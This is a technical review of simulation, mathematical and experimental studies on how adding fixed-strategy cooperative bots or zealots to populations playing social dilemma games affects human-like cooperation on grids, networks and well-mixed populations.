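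A bot surrounded by eight defectors also gives each of them a payoff of 1.1 per round indefinitely, whereas an ordinary cooperator in its place would soon defect. When bots are common, almost every defector has one as a neighbour. With bots placed at random, the proportion of players with no bot next to them falls from about 43 per cent at a bot share of 0.1 to 0.4 per cent at a share of 0.5.

This undermines clusters because they depend on cooperators having better neighbours than defectors do. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has three. Now replace half of all players with bots at random:

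| At r = 0.1 | Cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Defector's cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Half of all players are bots (average) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.35 | 6.05 |

Both players earn more with bots, but the cooperator's lead shrinks from 1.4 to 0.3. The defector gains more because it had more defecting neighbours for the bots to replace. At r = 0.15, the cooperator would lead by 1.1 without bots and fall slightly behind with them.

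On a more ragged border, a cooperator may have only one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Without bots, the cooperator then earns more than the defector for r up to 1/7. When half of the players are bots, it earns more on average only for r up to 1/15. These averages simplify a great deal, because real borders vary and players copy individuals, but they show how adding cooperators at random can weaken the advantage that cooperators get from clustering.

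The slight rise in cooperation above r = 0.13 is consistent with the same explanation. Random placement puts some bots next to many other bots. At r = 0.2, a bot with six cooperating neighbours earns 5.6, and a defector beside it with four cooperating neighbours earns 4.8. If the defector compares itself with this bot, it almost certainly becomes a cooperator. But it then earns only 3.2 from the same neighbours, so it is likely to switch back when it next compares itself with a successful defector. The bots therefore maintain some cooperation, but it does not accumulate.

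### Why a bot that sometimes defects does better

In two further versions of the model, a strategy is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a choice between cooperating and defecting. Ordinary players start with random numbers and copy one another's, while every bot stays at 0.9.

With continuous strategies, the number is a degree of cooperation. A player with the number 0.9 incurs 90 per cent of the cost of full cooperation and provides 90 per cent of the benefit. With mixed strategies, the number is the probability that the player cooperates rather than defects in each round, and its payoff depends on which it does.

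On the grid at s = 10, the bots reduced cooperation under continuous strategies, much as they had in the simplest version. Under mixed strategies, they increased cooperation at every temptation level tested, up to r = 0.2, and more bots had a larger effect.

Si and colleagues attribute the difference to how payoffs vary from round to round. The example with four cooperating neighbours at r = 0.1 illustrates this. A neighbouring ordinary player always defects and earns 4.4. The table gives the chance that this player copies the bot if it compares itself with the bot.

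| Type of bot | Bot earns | Chance that the defector copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.6 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Continuous strategy of 0.9 | 3.68 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Mixed strategy of 0.9, in a round when it cooperates | 3.6 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Mixed strategy of 0.9, in a round when it defects | 4.4 | 50 in 100 |

The mixed bot and the continuous bot both earn 3.68 on average. But the continuous bot earns less than the defector in every round, while the mixed bot matches the defector's earnings in one round out of ten. Averaged over all rounds, the defector has a 5% chance of copying the mixed bot, about 70 times its chance of copying the continuous bot.

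When the defector copies the mixed bot, it adopts the bot's 0.9 probability of cooperating, so it will cooperate in nine rounds out of ten from then on, even though the bot attracted it by defecting.

Luck plays a large part in this. In an example from Si and colleagues, an ordinary player has a bot on one side and an ordinary defector on the other. The bot happens to defect and earns 3(1 + r). The defector has four bots among its neighbours. If only two of them cooperate in that round, the defector earns 2(1 + r), and the player in the middle is better off copying the bot. If all four cooperate, the defector earns 4(1 + r) and looks like the better one to copy. Over time, the ordinary players split into a group that has adopted the bots' strategy and a group that always defects.

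Si and colleagues also varied how often the bots cooperated. Under mixed strategies, ordinary players cooperated most when the bots cooperated often but not always, at both r = 0.01 and r = 0.2.

It would be risky to conclude that real bots should defect now and then, because the ordinary players in this model judge a neighbour by its earnings in a single round but copy its long-run tendency, which nobody can observe in one round. A person who saw a bot defect and earn well might learn to defect. Someone who watched long enough to learn that the bot cooperates nine times in ten could also see that it earns less on average than a defector.

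### How closely players follow payoffs

Cooperative bots reduce cooperation only when selection is strong. At r = 0.1, Si and colleagues found that the three versions of the model diverge only when s is about 1 or higher. When selection is weaker, bots raise cooperation in all three. Players then copy almost at random, so a bot's low earnings have little effect on whether they copy it. Ordinary players sometimes copy bots but bots never copy anyone, so even random copying gradually moves the population towards the bots' strategy.

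In well-mixed populations, the bots still raise cooperation under much stronger selection, up to an s of about 100 at r = 0.1. Simulations by Sharma and colleagues show a similar difference. At s = 10, cooperative bots raised cooperation in a well-mixed population but could reduce it on a grid where each player has four neighbours.

Part of this contrast comes from how payoffs are calculated. Sharma and colleagues use a player's average payoff per meeting in the well-mixed population, but its total payoff from four neighbours on the grid. At r = 0.2, a defector earns 0.2 more than a cooperator on average, or 0.8 more in total if both have equally cooperative neighbours. With s = 10, a defector copies the cooperator about 12 times in 100 in the well-mixed population and 3 times in 10,000 on the grid. The same s therefore represents much stronger selection on the grid, and comparing the two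 at equal s exaggerates the effect of the grid itself.

### Bots that give defectors less

If the trouble is that bots enrich defectors, bots that stop doing so should work better. Several studies test this in different ways.

*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of the payments. Its bots occupy sites on a full grid, where each site has eight neighbours, but they do not play the game, so they set no example. Each bot either adds a fixed amount to every neighbour's payoff or subtracts a fixed amount from it, whether the neighbour cooperates or defects.

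At r = 0.05, 58 per cent of the players cooperate without bots, and fewer do when bots give every neighbour 1. A cooperative bot gives almost the same amounts at this temptation, 1 to a cooperator and 1.05 to a defector. Payments of this size can therefore reduce cooperation even when players don't compare themselves with bots. He and colleagues found that the bots had more defectors than cooperators around them when clusters could expand, so most of what they gave went to defectors.

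Bots that take 1 from every neighbour have the opposite effect, for the same reason. At r = 0.05, a bot share of 0.1 is enough to keep cooperation high. At r = 0.14, where clusters fail without bots, high cooperation can be sustained only by a moderate share of bots that take less than about 0.28. Even bots that neither give nor take can help, because they act like empty sites that separate players.

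Despite these gains, the players' average earnings can fall while cooperation stays high, because each bot takes up a site where an ordinary player could have had a partner. Too many bots also isolate the clusters and keep them from growing.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect with bots that refuse to play. Their players can cooperate, defect or opt out, and opting out gives both partners the same small payoff. Bots that always opt out offer defectors nothing to exploit. On the grid at s = 10, these bots raised cooperation at every temptation tested. At r = 0.5, a bot share of 0.4 eliminated the defectors and let cooperators spread. A share of 0.5 also eliminated the defectors, but the bots kept the cooperators' clusters from expanding, and cooperation was lower.

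Shen and colleagues' bots cooperate and then punish anyone who defects against them. Punishing lowers the bot's payoff by 0.1 and the defector's by 0.3. A defector therefore gets 1 + r − 0.3 against such a bot, which is less than a cooperator's payoff of 1 if r is below 0.3. In a well-mixed population with a bot share of 0.5, the bots' strategy does take over for r up to about 0.3.

On a grid with four neighbours, the improvement is much smaller. Cooperators who punish can take over at values of r up to about 0.17 without bots, and up to about 0.2 with a bot share of 0.5. At r = 0.4, fewer than 10 per cent of ordinary players adopt the bots' strategy. Players next to a bot may adopt it, but they rarely win over their own neighbours.

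Shen and colleagues got much better results when players sometimes copied the most common strategy around them instead of a successful one. When players did this in 5 per cent of updates, a bot share of 0.3 was enough for the bots' strategy to take over completely at r = 0.2. At 30 per cent of updates, the share needed was 0.15 at r = 0.2 and 0.4 at r = 0.4. Copying the majority lets the small groups around bots grow into large clusters, because a common strategy can spread even if it earns a lower payoff.

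*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares "Samaritan" bots, which always cooperate, with "Discriminatory" bots, which cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In a well-mixed population of 100 ordinary players and up to 100 bots, Samaritan bots promoted more cooperation when selection was weak (s = 0.1), while Discriminatory bots promoted more when it was strong (s = 2.5).

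A Samaritan bot always cooperates, so others can copy its cooperation, which matters most when players copy without much regard to payoffs. A Discriminatory bot does whatever its partner does, so a defector who meets one sees only defection. But Discriminatory bots make cooperation more profitable. At r = 0.5, cooperators earn more than defectors once these bots make up more than a third of the population, and under strong selection this raises cooperation.

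Booker and colleagues assume that the bots recognise each partner's intentions perfectly, which a real bot could not do. They also tested Samaritan bots on a grid where each player has four neighbours and the temptation to defect is very high (r = 1). Cooperation was high under weak selection there too, and it rose with the share of bots.

### Other games and other networks

The effect of cooperative bots varies between social dilemmas. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares the prisoner's dilemma with the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. A player does best by doing the opposite of its partner in the snowdrift game, and by doing the same as its partner in the stag hunt.

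These incentives largely determine how bots affect a well-mixed population under strong selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns a higher payoff whatever the bots do, so they change little. In the stag hunt, cooperative bots make cooperation the better reply. With the payoffs Guo and colleagues chose, everyone ends up cooperating if a third of the population are cooperative bots, however few ordinary players cooperated at the start. In the snowdrift game, bots that always defect lead all ordinary players to cooperate once they make up about 29 per cent of the population. Cooperative bots encourage defection in this game, and all ordinary players defect when these bots exceed about 71 per cent of the population.

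The benefit in the stag hunt may be smaller in larger groups. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* that a minority of zealots makes it easier for cooperation to start in a well-mixed population but lowers the level at which it settles.

Guo and colleagues then put bots on a full grid where each player had four neighbours and about 49 per cent of the players were bots. In the stag hunt, ordinary players again cooperated more when the bots did. In the snowdrift game, all the bots reduced cooperation, and those that cooperated more often reduced it further. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bots increased cooperation, and the most cooperative bots increased it most.

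That last result may still be compatible with the harm that Si and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues used a single set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma on the grid. A defector earns 0.3 more than a cooperator when the partner cooperates and 0.2 more when the partner defects, so the game is about as hard as one with r between 0.2 and 0.3. If clusters do poorly without bots at these payoffs, the bots have little cooperation to destroy, and even a modest number of cooperators around them is an improvement. Si and colleagues also found that bots raised cooperation where clusters fail. Testing lower temptations on the same grid would show whether the bots become harmful.

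A grid also gives every bot the same number of neighbours, unlike most social networks. Guo and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 players in which a few players, the hubs, have very many connections. Ten bots placed at random made almost no difference, but ten on the largest hubs raised cooperation considerably in the prisoner's dilemma. Shen and colleagues found the same with punishing bots. At r = 0.5, the bots' strategy took over with a bot share of 0.02 when the bots were on hubs, compared with 0.25 when they were placed at random. An operator who can place bots on a network's hubs may therefore need far fewer bots.

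### Comparing fixed and moving players

The study by Si and colleagues and the moving-player study by Shi and colleagues reach contrasting results, but they share two authors, Chen Shen and Jun Tanimoto. The two models differ in several ways, and only some of these differences have been tested separately.

| Feature | Shi and colleagues | Si and colleagues | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sites | Many or few, depending on density | None | Density, but only with players who can move |
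| Movement | Ordinary players and most bots | Nobody | Static bots among moving players |
| Neighbours | Four | Eight | Four, eight and twelve, with players who can move |
| Copying rule | Best earner | Fermi, s = 10 | Different values of s on a fixed grid |
| Bot share | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Yes, in both models |
| Cooperation level of bots | 1 | 0.9 | Yes, in both models |

The number of neighbours explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, because clusters of cooperators break down at a lower temptation to defect when players have eight neighbours. The proportion of bots can't explain the disagreement, since both studies tested the same range of proportions.

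Still, Shen and colleagues found that bots reduced cooperation when players had four neighbours, so the harm does not require eight. Bots also reduced cooperation in the dense populations of Shi and colleagues when players had more than four neighbours, so the harm does not require the Fermi rule or a ban on movement either. The grid was full or crowded in all of these cases.

Crowding matters because it keeps defectors next to bots. The border calculation assumed that the bots were spread evenly among cooperators and defectors, but movement can concentrate them around cooperators.

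This explanation fits the results, but the tests don't yet separate the effect of empty sites from that of movement. He and colleagues found that inactive bots, which work like empty sites, can raise cooperation even though nobody moves. Some of the benefit in the moving-player model could therefore come from the empty sites alone. The fixed-grid studies with cooperative bots have no empty sites, and when Shi and colleagues made the bots static, the ordinary players could still move.

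The effect of the copying rule is also partly unresolved. Shen and colleagues also tried a rule without copying on their fixed grid, much like the one that Shi and colleagues gave to players without full information. Under this rule, bots that always cooperate had little effect on cooperation rather than reducing it. This suggests that the harm depends on players copying successful defectors. None of these fixed-grid studies uses the best-earner rule, so they do not show what would happen under it.

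Simulations could easily settle both points. Si and colleagues have also published their code. Someone could start with the full grid, remove some players without letting the others move, then allow movement, and then change the copying rule, measuring the bots' effect after each step.

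## Mathematical results: copying the bots and exploiting them

Players around a cooperative bot may copy it, and they also earn more because of it, especially if they defect. Most simulations combine these two effects, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Some models are simple enough to solve with algebra, and several of these include only one of the effects.

### Bots as examples to copy

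In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda considers a very large well-mixed population with y cooperative bots for every ordinary player. The bot share is then y/(1 + y). From time to time, an ordinary player drops its strategy and copies someone from the whole population, bots included. Its chance of choosing a particular player is proportional to

1 − w + w × (that player's average payoff per meeting).

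The selection strength w ranges from 0, where the choice is completely random, to 1, where it depends only on payoffs.

In Masuda's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator (with T above 1), and all other payoffs are zero. If a share x of the ordinary players cooperate, x changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − x) × [(1 − w)y + w(x + y)(x + y − Tx)/(1 + y)].

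The term (1 − w)y comes from copying that ignores payoffs. It is positive whenever there are bots and w is below 1, because ordinary players copy bots but bots copy nobody. The rest of the bracket is the effect of payoffs. Without bots, this effect is negative and cooperation dies out.

With bots, the bracket is positive at x = 0 and crosses zero at most once as x rises. If it is still positive at x = 1, cooperation spreads to everyone. Setting x = 1 gives the condition

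T < 1 + y/w.

Halving the selection strength w therefore helps as much as doubling the number of bots. With T = 1.5 and one bot for every ten ordinary players (a bot share of about 0.09), all the ordinary players end up cooperating at w = 0.1, but only 20 per cent do at w = 1.

For a game with the payoffs 1, −r, 1 + r and 0, the same steps give a simpler condition, y > wr. At w = 0.1, a bot share of about 0.02 is enough when r = 0.2, and about 0.04 when r = 0.4.

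To see why, suppose that nearly everyone cooperates. A cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns 1 + r, so players are 1 + wr times as likely to copy a given defector as a given cooperator, which favours defection. But the bots give the remaining defectors 1 + y times as many cooperators to copy, without adding anyone who could switch to defection. Cooperation is favoured overall if 1 + y is larger than 1 + wr.

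Masuda also tried imperfect zealots, which sometimes copy others as ordinary players do. Zealots that stuck to cooperation in 90 per cent of their updates did almost as well as perfect ones. The number of zealots mattered much more than how consistently they cooperated.

With a selection strength of 0.1 and T = 2, players would be only 11/9 times as likely to copy someone with the highest possible payoff as someone with the lowest. Masuda considers selection this weak compatible with experiments in which people's copying followed payoffs only loosely.

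### Certain success that may never arrive

If a finite population includes cooperative bots that players can copy, every ordinary player eventually cooperates, however strong the selection. Even when all ordinary players defect, one of them may still copy a bot. Chance will therefore sooner or later bring the population to full cooperation, where it stays because no defector is left to copy.

Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore ask how long this takes when all N ordinary players start as defectors. The average waiting time depends on the same condition as before. It grows roughly as N ln N if T is below 1 + y/w, and as √N × exp(γN) if T is above it, where γ is a positive number that depends on the payoffs and the number of bots.

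With T = 1.5 and one bot for every ten ordinary players, the dividing line is at w = 0.2. Below it, going from 100 to 200 ordinary players makes the wait a little more than twice as long. At w = 1, γ is about 0.18, and the same change makes the wait tens of millions of times longer. A large population would in practice stay near the 20 per cent cooperation that Masuda's equation predicts, even though eventual success is certain.

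For any payoffs, cooperation spreads quickly if there are bots and selection is weak enough. Without bots, a population that is slow to reach cooperation remains exponentially slow when selection is weakened.

### Why selection has to be weak

Under Masuda's main copying rule, selection is fairly mild even at its strongest. A player's chance of being copied can't be negative, so with the payoffs 1, −r, 1 + r and 0, the selection strength w can't exceed 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.2, when nearly everyone cooperates, players are therefore at most 1.17 times as likely to copy a given defector as a given cooperator. The Fermi rule has no such limit.

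Cardillo and Masuda (2020), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, analyse bots under the Fermi rule. Players again meet everyone equally often and compare average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with temptation r, a defector is ahead by r whatever the others do, which makes their equation easy to solve. The fraction of ordinary players who cooperate settles at

y / (exp(sr) − 1),

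or at 1 if this expression is larger than 1. Everyone cooperates once the bot share reaches 1 − exp(−sr). The table gives some values calculated from these two expressions.

| Temptation | Selection strength s | Cooperation at a bot share of 0.1 | Bot share at which everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2% | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.04 |
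| 0.4 | 1 | 23% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.98 |

As in Masuda's model, the bots multiply the number of cooperators that a defector can copy by 1 + y, but the advantage they have to overcome is now exp(sr). At r = 0.2, this is 1.02 for s = 0.1 and 7.4 for s = 10, so at s = 10 bots would have to make up most of the population before the rest came to cooperate by copying them.

Cooperation here rises in proportion to y, with no tipping point. Cardillo and Masuda looked for a "critical mass" of zealots that would suddenly bring everyone else to cooperate, and found one in the stag hunt. In that game, each new cooperator makes cooperation more profitable for everyone else, which leads more players to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a new cooperator doesn't change the defectors' advantage, which stays at r.

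Weak selection also helps in the stag hunt. For the payoffs analysed in a very large population, the critical mass was about 0.4 zealots per ordinary player at selection strength s = 10, but only 0.08 at s = 1. At s = 100, no critical mass was found, and the outcome depended on how many players cooperated at the start.

The simulations also included networks of 1,000 players with six neighbours each on average. In the prisoner's dilemma at s = 10, networks with hubs showed a critical mass at a zealot share of about 0.25. This result depended on players comparing total payoffs, which are high for hubs. Results on the hub networks changed when players compared average payoffs per neighbour instead.

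The well-mixed formula never gives less cooperation with bots than without them, whereas Si and colleagues found that bots reduced cooperation on a grid under strong selection. Bots can reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players have particular neighbours, because the bots can then change how well a player does relative to a neighbour.

### Bots as a source of payoff

Now suppose that players never copy the bots, and bots affect players only through what players earn from meeting them. In a well-mixed population, cooperative bots then don't change how players behave. Everyone earns more, but a defector still earns r more than a cooperator in every meeting.

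The same is true of groups. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, use a public goods game with k + 1 members, who each pay one unit into the shared pot or keep it. The pot grows by a factor F before the members share it out. If n of a player's k partners contribute, the player earns

- F(n + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 if it contributes
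- Fn/(k + 1) if it does not.

Contributing changes a player's payoff by F/(k + 1) − 1. This doesn't depend on n, so whatever the other members do, a player gains by contributing only if F is above k + 1. In a group of five, F must be above 5, even though the group as a whole gains whenever F is above 1.

Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents, which are simple rules like the bots in the other models. Only the players' strategies evolved, over thousands of generations. In one scenario, the agents always had to contribute. Contributions rose in the population as a whole, but only because the agents were making them. The players still needed a factor of k + 1 to contribute.

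In another scenario, each player could set how often the agents around it contributed. Unless the factor was above k + 1, players evolved to keep their own unit and have the agents contribute. *Study asks*, Michigan State University's news item on the paper's publication in *npj Complexity*, reports that this made the situation worse. In the preprint, though, players still need the same factor before they contribute.

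Only agents that mimic the player lowered it. Let m be the average share of a player's partners who are such agents. If the player contributes, mk agents contribute with it. If it doesn't, they don't either. The other (1 − m)k partners are players, and suppose that h of them contribute whatever this player does. The player then earns

- F(1 + mk + h)/(k + 1) − 1 if it contributes
- Fh/(k + 1) if it does not.

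Again h drops out of the difference, and contributing is better if

F > (k + 1)/(mk + 1).

For example, suppose a player is in a group of five (k = 4) with F = 3, where two of the player's four partners are agents and one of the other two contributes. The player gains 0.4 by withholding, and each member would earn 2 if all contributed. Dividing 0.4 by 2 gives the corresponding temptation, r = 0.2.

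| What the two agents do | Player earns by contributing | Player earns by not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Do what the player does | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A player who contributes earns the same in both rows. The mimicking agents work by withholding the 1.2 that a defector would otherwise collect from them. The necessary factor falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of the partners mimic, to 1.67 when half do, and to 1 when all do, which removes the dilemma.

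In Hintze and Adami's simulations, players switched to contributing at factors close to these values. But the formula assumes that every agent in the group follows the player whose payoff it is used to calculate. A group with two agents has three people, who may choose differently. If each agent copied one of the three at random, a player would influence two thirds of an agent on average rather than two, and the necessary factor would be 3, not 1.67. In general, it would equal the number of people in the group, so the agents would only make the group behave like a smaller one.

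Mimicry also requires an agent to know the player's choice before making its own. In a game played once, without a record of earlier behaviour, the agent has no obvious way to find out. Hintze and Adami avoid this problem by giving the agents the player's probability of contributing.

### Bots on a network that nobody copies

Network structure complicates the payoff effect, because a bot can change how well cooperators do compared with nearby defectors. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derive formulas for networks where each player has k neighbours. They place bots at random on a share q of the sites. To update, an ordinary player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, with a slight preference for higher earners. In the basic version of the model, it cannot copy a bot.

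Players occasionally pick a strategy at random instead, but so rarely that nearly everyone has the same strategy most of the time. The population switches between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection. Fu and colleagues call cooperation favoured if cooperators make up more than half of the ordinary players on average over the long run.

A bot pays a cooperator one amount and a defector another. Let D be how much more it pays the cooperator. For a game with a benefit b and a cost c, their general formula reduces to the condition

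b − kc + q(k − 1)(D + c) > 0.

Without bots, q is zero and the condition becomes b/c > k, as in Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues. With four neighbours, this means r < 1/3.

Fu and colleagues concentrate on two types of bot. Neutral bots pay nothing to anyone, so D = 0. Bots that resemble tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind, cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They pay a cooperator b − c and a defector nothing, so D = b − c. The smallest bot shares at which cooperation is favoured, when it would not be without bots, are

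- (k − b/c)/(k − 1) for neutral bots
- (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots.

At r = 0.4 with four neighbours, where b/c is 3.5, these come to about 0.17 and 0.05.

A neutral bot can help cooperators by doing nothing, because a cooperator incurs no cost when it meets one. Normally a cooperator incurs the cost c in all k of its meetings, which puts it at a disadvantage against a defector. When an ordinary player considers copying a neighbour, that neighbour has at least one ordinary partner, the player considering it. Each of the neighbour's other k − 1 partners is a bot with probability q, so it has k − q(k − 1) ordinary partners on average. This number replaces k in the condition. At q = 1/6 and k = 4, it is 3.5.

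This mechanism needs a network. He and colleagues found that their bots, which treat everyone alike, can't shift a well-mixed population away from defection.

Against a bot that always cooperates, a cooperator earns b − c and a defector earns b, so D is −c. The term D + c is then zero, and the condition remains b/c > k however many bots there are. A cooperator loses c when it meets a cooperative bot, just as it does with an ordinary partner, while the bot gives the benefit b to cooperators and defectors alike, so the cooperator's handicap is still kc. Fu and colleagues do not work out this case in the main article, but the result follows from their formula. It holds only if nobody copies the bots.

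Bots that do not affect the condition can still affect how much players cooperate. The next table gives average cooperation at a bot share of 0.4, calculated from the published formula for one of the networks that Fu and colleagues simulated. The network has 800 sites with four neighbours each, and the selection strength is 0.002.

| At r = 0.4 | Bot pays a cooperator | Bot pays a defector | Bot share needed to favour cooperation | Average cooperation |
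|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | – | – | – | 42% |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1.4 | Impossible | 46% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 55% |
| Tit-for-tat-like | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 78% |

The cooperative bots bring cooperation a little closer to one half but can't take it past that point. At r = 0.2, where cooperation is favoured without bots, this means a fall from 66 to 58 per cent. In Si and colleagues' grid simulations, bots likewise reduced cooperation at low temptation and raised it slightly at higher temptation. The players in those simulations followed payoffs far more closely and could copy the bots, so the cause may differ.

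In the formula, cooperation moves towards one half because payoffs matter only when a player can choose between neighbours, and a player with a single ordinary neighbour has no choice. With four neighbours, about 18 per cent of players have at most one ordinary neighbour when the bot share is 0.4, and about 82 per cent do when it is 0.8. At the higher share, selection barely favours either strategy, and random changes determine the outcome.

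### Why an intermediate bot share is best

Adding neutral or tit-for-tat-like bots improves a cooperator's position relative to a defector, but it also separates the ordinary players, who can no longer learn from one another. Cooperation therefore peaks at an intermediate share of bots, which Fu and colleagues call a "Goldilocks" effect. At r = 0.4 with four neighbours, the formula gives a peak at a bot share of about 0.41 for tit-for-tat-like bots and 0.48 for neutral ones. Cooperation in their simulations also peaked at a share between 0.4 and 0.5.

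An operator would rarely want so many bots, so the smaller share at which cooperation becomes favoured is more useful for planning. But "favoured" is a weak standard, because just above that share, cooperation is only slightly more common than defection over a very long time.

The peak also comes from a model with extremely weak selection. At a selection strength of 0.002, a neighbour who earns 1 more than another is only 0.2 per cent more likely to be copied. Such small preferences add up over very many updates and so affect the long-run average, but a group of people would not make enough decisions for that to happen. Fu and colleagues list stronger selection among the questions for further work.

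An extension of their model lets ordinary players copy the bots too. The condition b/c > k for cooperative bots no longer applies there, because the bots would influence players by example as well as through payoffs. When selection is this weak, the effect of example could easily be the larger of the two. In the well-mixed models, a few bots are then enough to make everyone cooperate.

Fu and colleagues also tried agents run by large language models, with instructions to be generous, harsh or insistent. The insistent agents always cooperated. The researchers again report a minimum and a best number of agents, and both depend on how strictly the agents respond to defection. The ordinary players around the agents were still simulated.

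### When players can both copy bots and earn from them

If copying works best under weak selection, and rewarding the right players does not depend on anyone copying a bot, the best type of bot should change as selection gets stronger. Booker and colleagues' comparison of Samaritan and Discriminatory bots fits this prediction. Discriminatory bots did better under strong selection, and they give their partners exactly the same payoffs as a tit-for-tat-like bot does.

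Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, find a similar change in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. In this model, proposers offer either 50 or 10 per cent, and receivers either accept any offer or insist on 50 per cent. Each role has 100 ordinary players, who copy others in the same role by the Fermi rule.

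Song and colleagues add generous bots to the proposers and strict bots to the receivers. Generous bots always offer half, and strict bots refuse anything less. Ordinary players can copy both types. But a generous bot pays all receivers the same, so it gives them no reason to insist on a fair offer. A strict bot makes low offers less profitable by refusing them.

At s = 0.1, a single strict bot makes both groups almost always fair. A single generous bot does the same for the proposers but only partly for the receivers. At s = 100, generous bots alone have no effect in either group, while about 58 strict bots still produce full fairness. Generous bots help at this selection strength only when mixed with strict ones. For example, 38 generous and 20 strict bots do as well as 58 strict ones.

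Song and colleagues then replaced the generous bots with selective ones, which offer half only to receivers who would refuse anything less. Under strong selection, fewer selective bots were needed than bots of either other type. But the model simply gives them advance knowledge of what each partner will do, as with tit-for-tat-like and mimicking bots.

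## Experiments on how people play on grids and networks

Ordinary players in the simulations copy neighbours who earn more than they do, and the effect of cooperative bots depends heavily on how closely these players follow earnings. To test whether people behave this way, several research groups have put participants on virtual grids and networks and paid them according to their payoffs in the game. These experiments had no bots, so they test the models' assumptions about people.

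In each round, participants chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Most of the researchers compared people who kept the same neighbours with people who got new ones every round. If clusters protect cooperators, cooperation should be higher when neighbours stay the same.

### Fixed and reshuffled neighbours

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 German students and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 by 4 grid, where everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 a computer reshuffled everyone after each round. If two neighbours both cooperated, they earned 30 cents each, and if both defected, they earned 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. Cooperating therefore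 cost 10 cents and gave the neighbour 30 cents, so the temptation was r = 0.5.

Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both kinds of group and then declined. Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

A grid of 16 people leaves little room for clusters. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues therefore put 169 students on a 13 by 13 grid with eight neighbours each. They modelled the setup on Nowak and May's original simulations. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with reshuffled neighbours, then 58 with fixed neighbours again.

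In the opening part, more than half of the students cooperated at first, but cooperation fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. In the final part, it started at 32 per cent and fell faster. Cooperation stayed at around 20 per cent when neighbours were reshuffled, and it ended up at about the same level on the fixed grid. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues also simulated the best-earner rule on a grid of this size with these payoffs. Cooperation in the simulations either died out or took over almost completely, depending on the starting arrangement, but neither happened among the students.

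In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) report the largest of these experiments, with 1,229 final-year students from 42 Spanish high schools. They used the same relative payoffs and placed 625 students on a 25 by 25 grid, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16. Cooperation followed almost the same course on both, dropping quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent and then drifting down to about 30 per cent. Many earlier simulations had suggested that networks with hubs would be especially good for cooperation.

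In both Spanish experiments, the people who played with reshuffled neighbours had already played with fixed ones, so what they had learned may have affected the comparison. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, and they found no benefit from fixed neighbours either.

### Do people copy the best earner?

At the start of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62 per cent of choices matched the best-earner rule, and the share rose as the game went on. This doesn't show that players were copying the best earner in their neighbourhood. The best earner was nearly always a defector, so players who defected for any other reason usually matched the rule too.

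Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the choices of the same 400 students to test whether they copied their neighbours or matched them by chance. They shuffled who was next to whom 10,000 times, keeping each student's sequence of choices intact. The real neighbourhoods produced only slightly more matches than the shuffled ones, though the difference was statistically significant. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues found no significant difference in a similar test on their own data, and nobody in their experiment reported copying the best-earning neighbour.

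People also switched to strategies that none of their neighbours were using. In Traulsen and colleagues' fixed groups, cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although this happened in only 45 situations. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, in 1,400 situations. The copying rules in the bot simulations allow neither switch. Switching this often breaks up clusters from the inside. When Traulsen and colleagues added this switching to a simulation of the best-earner rule, fixed and reshuffled neighbours gave almost the same level of cooperation.

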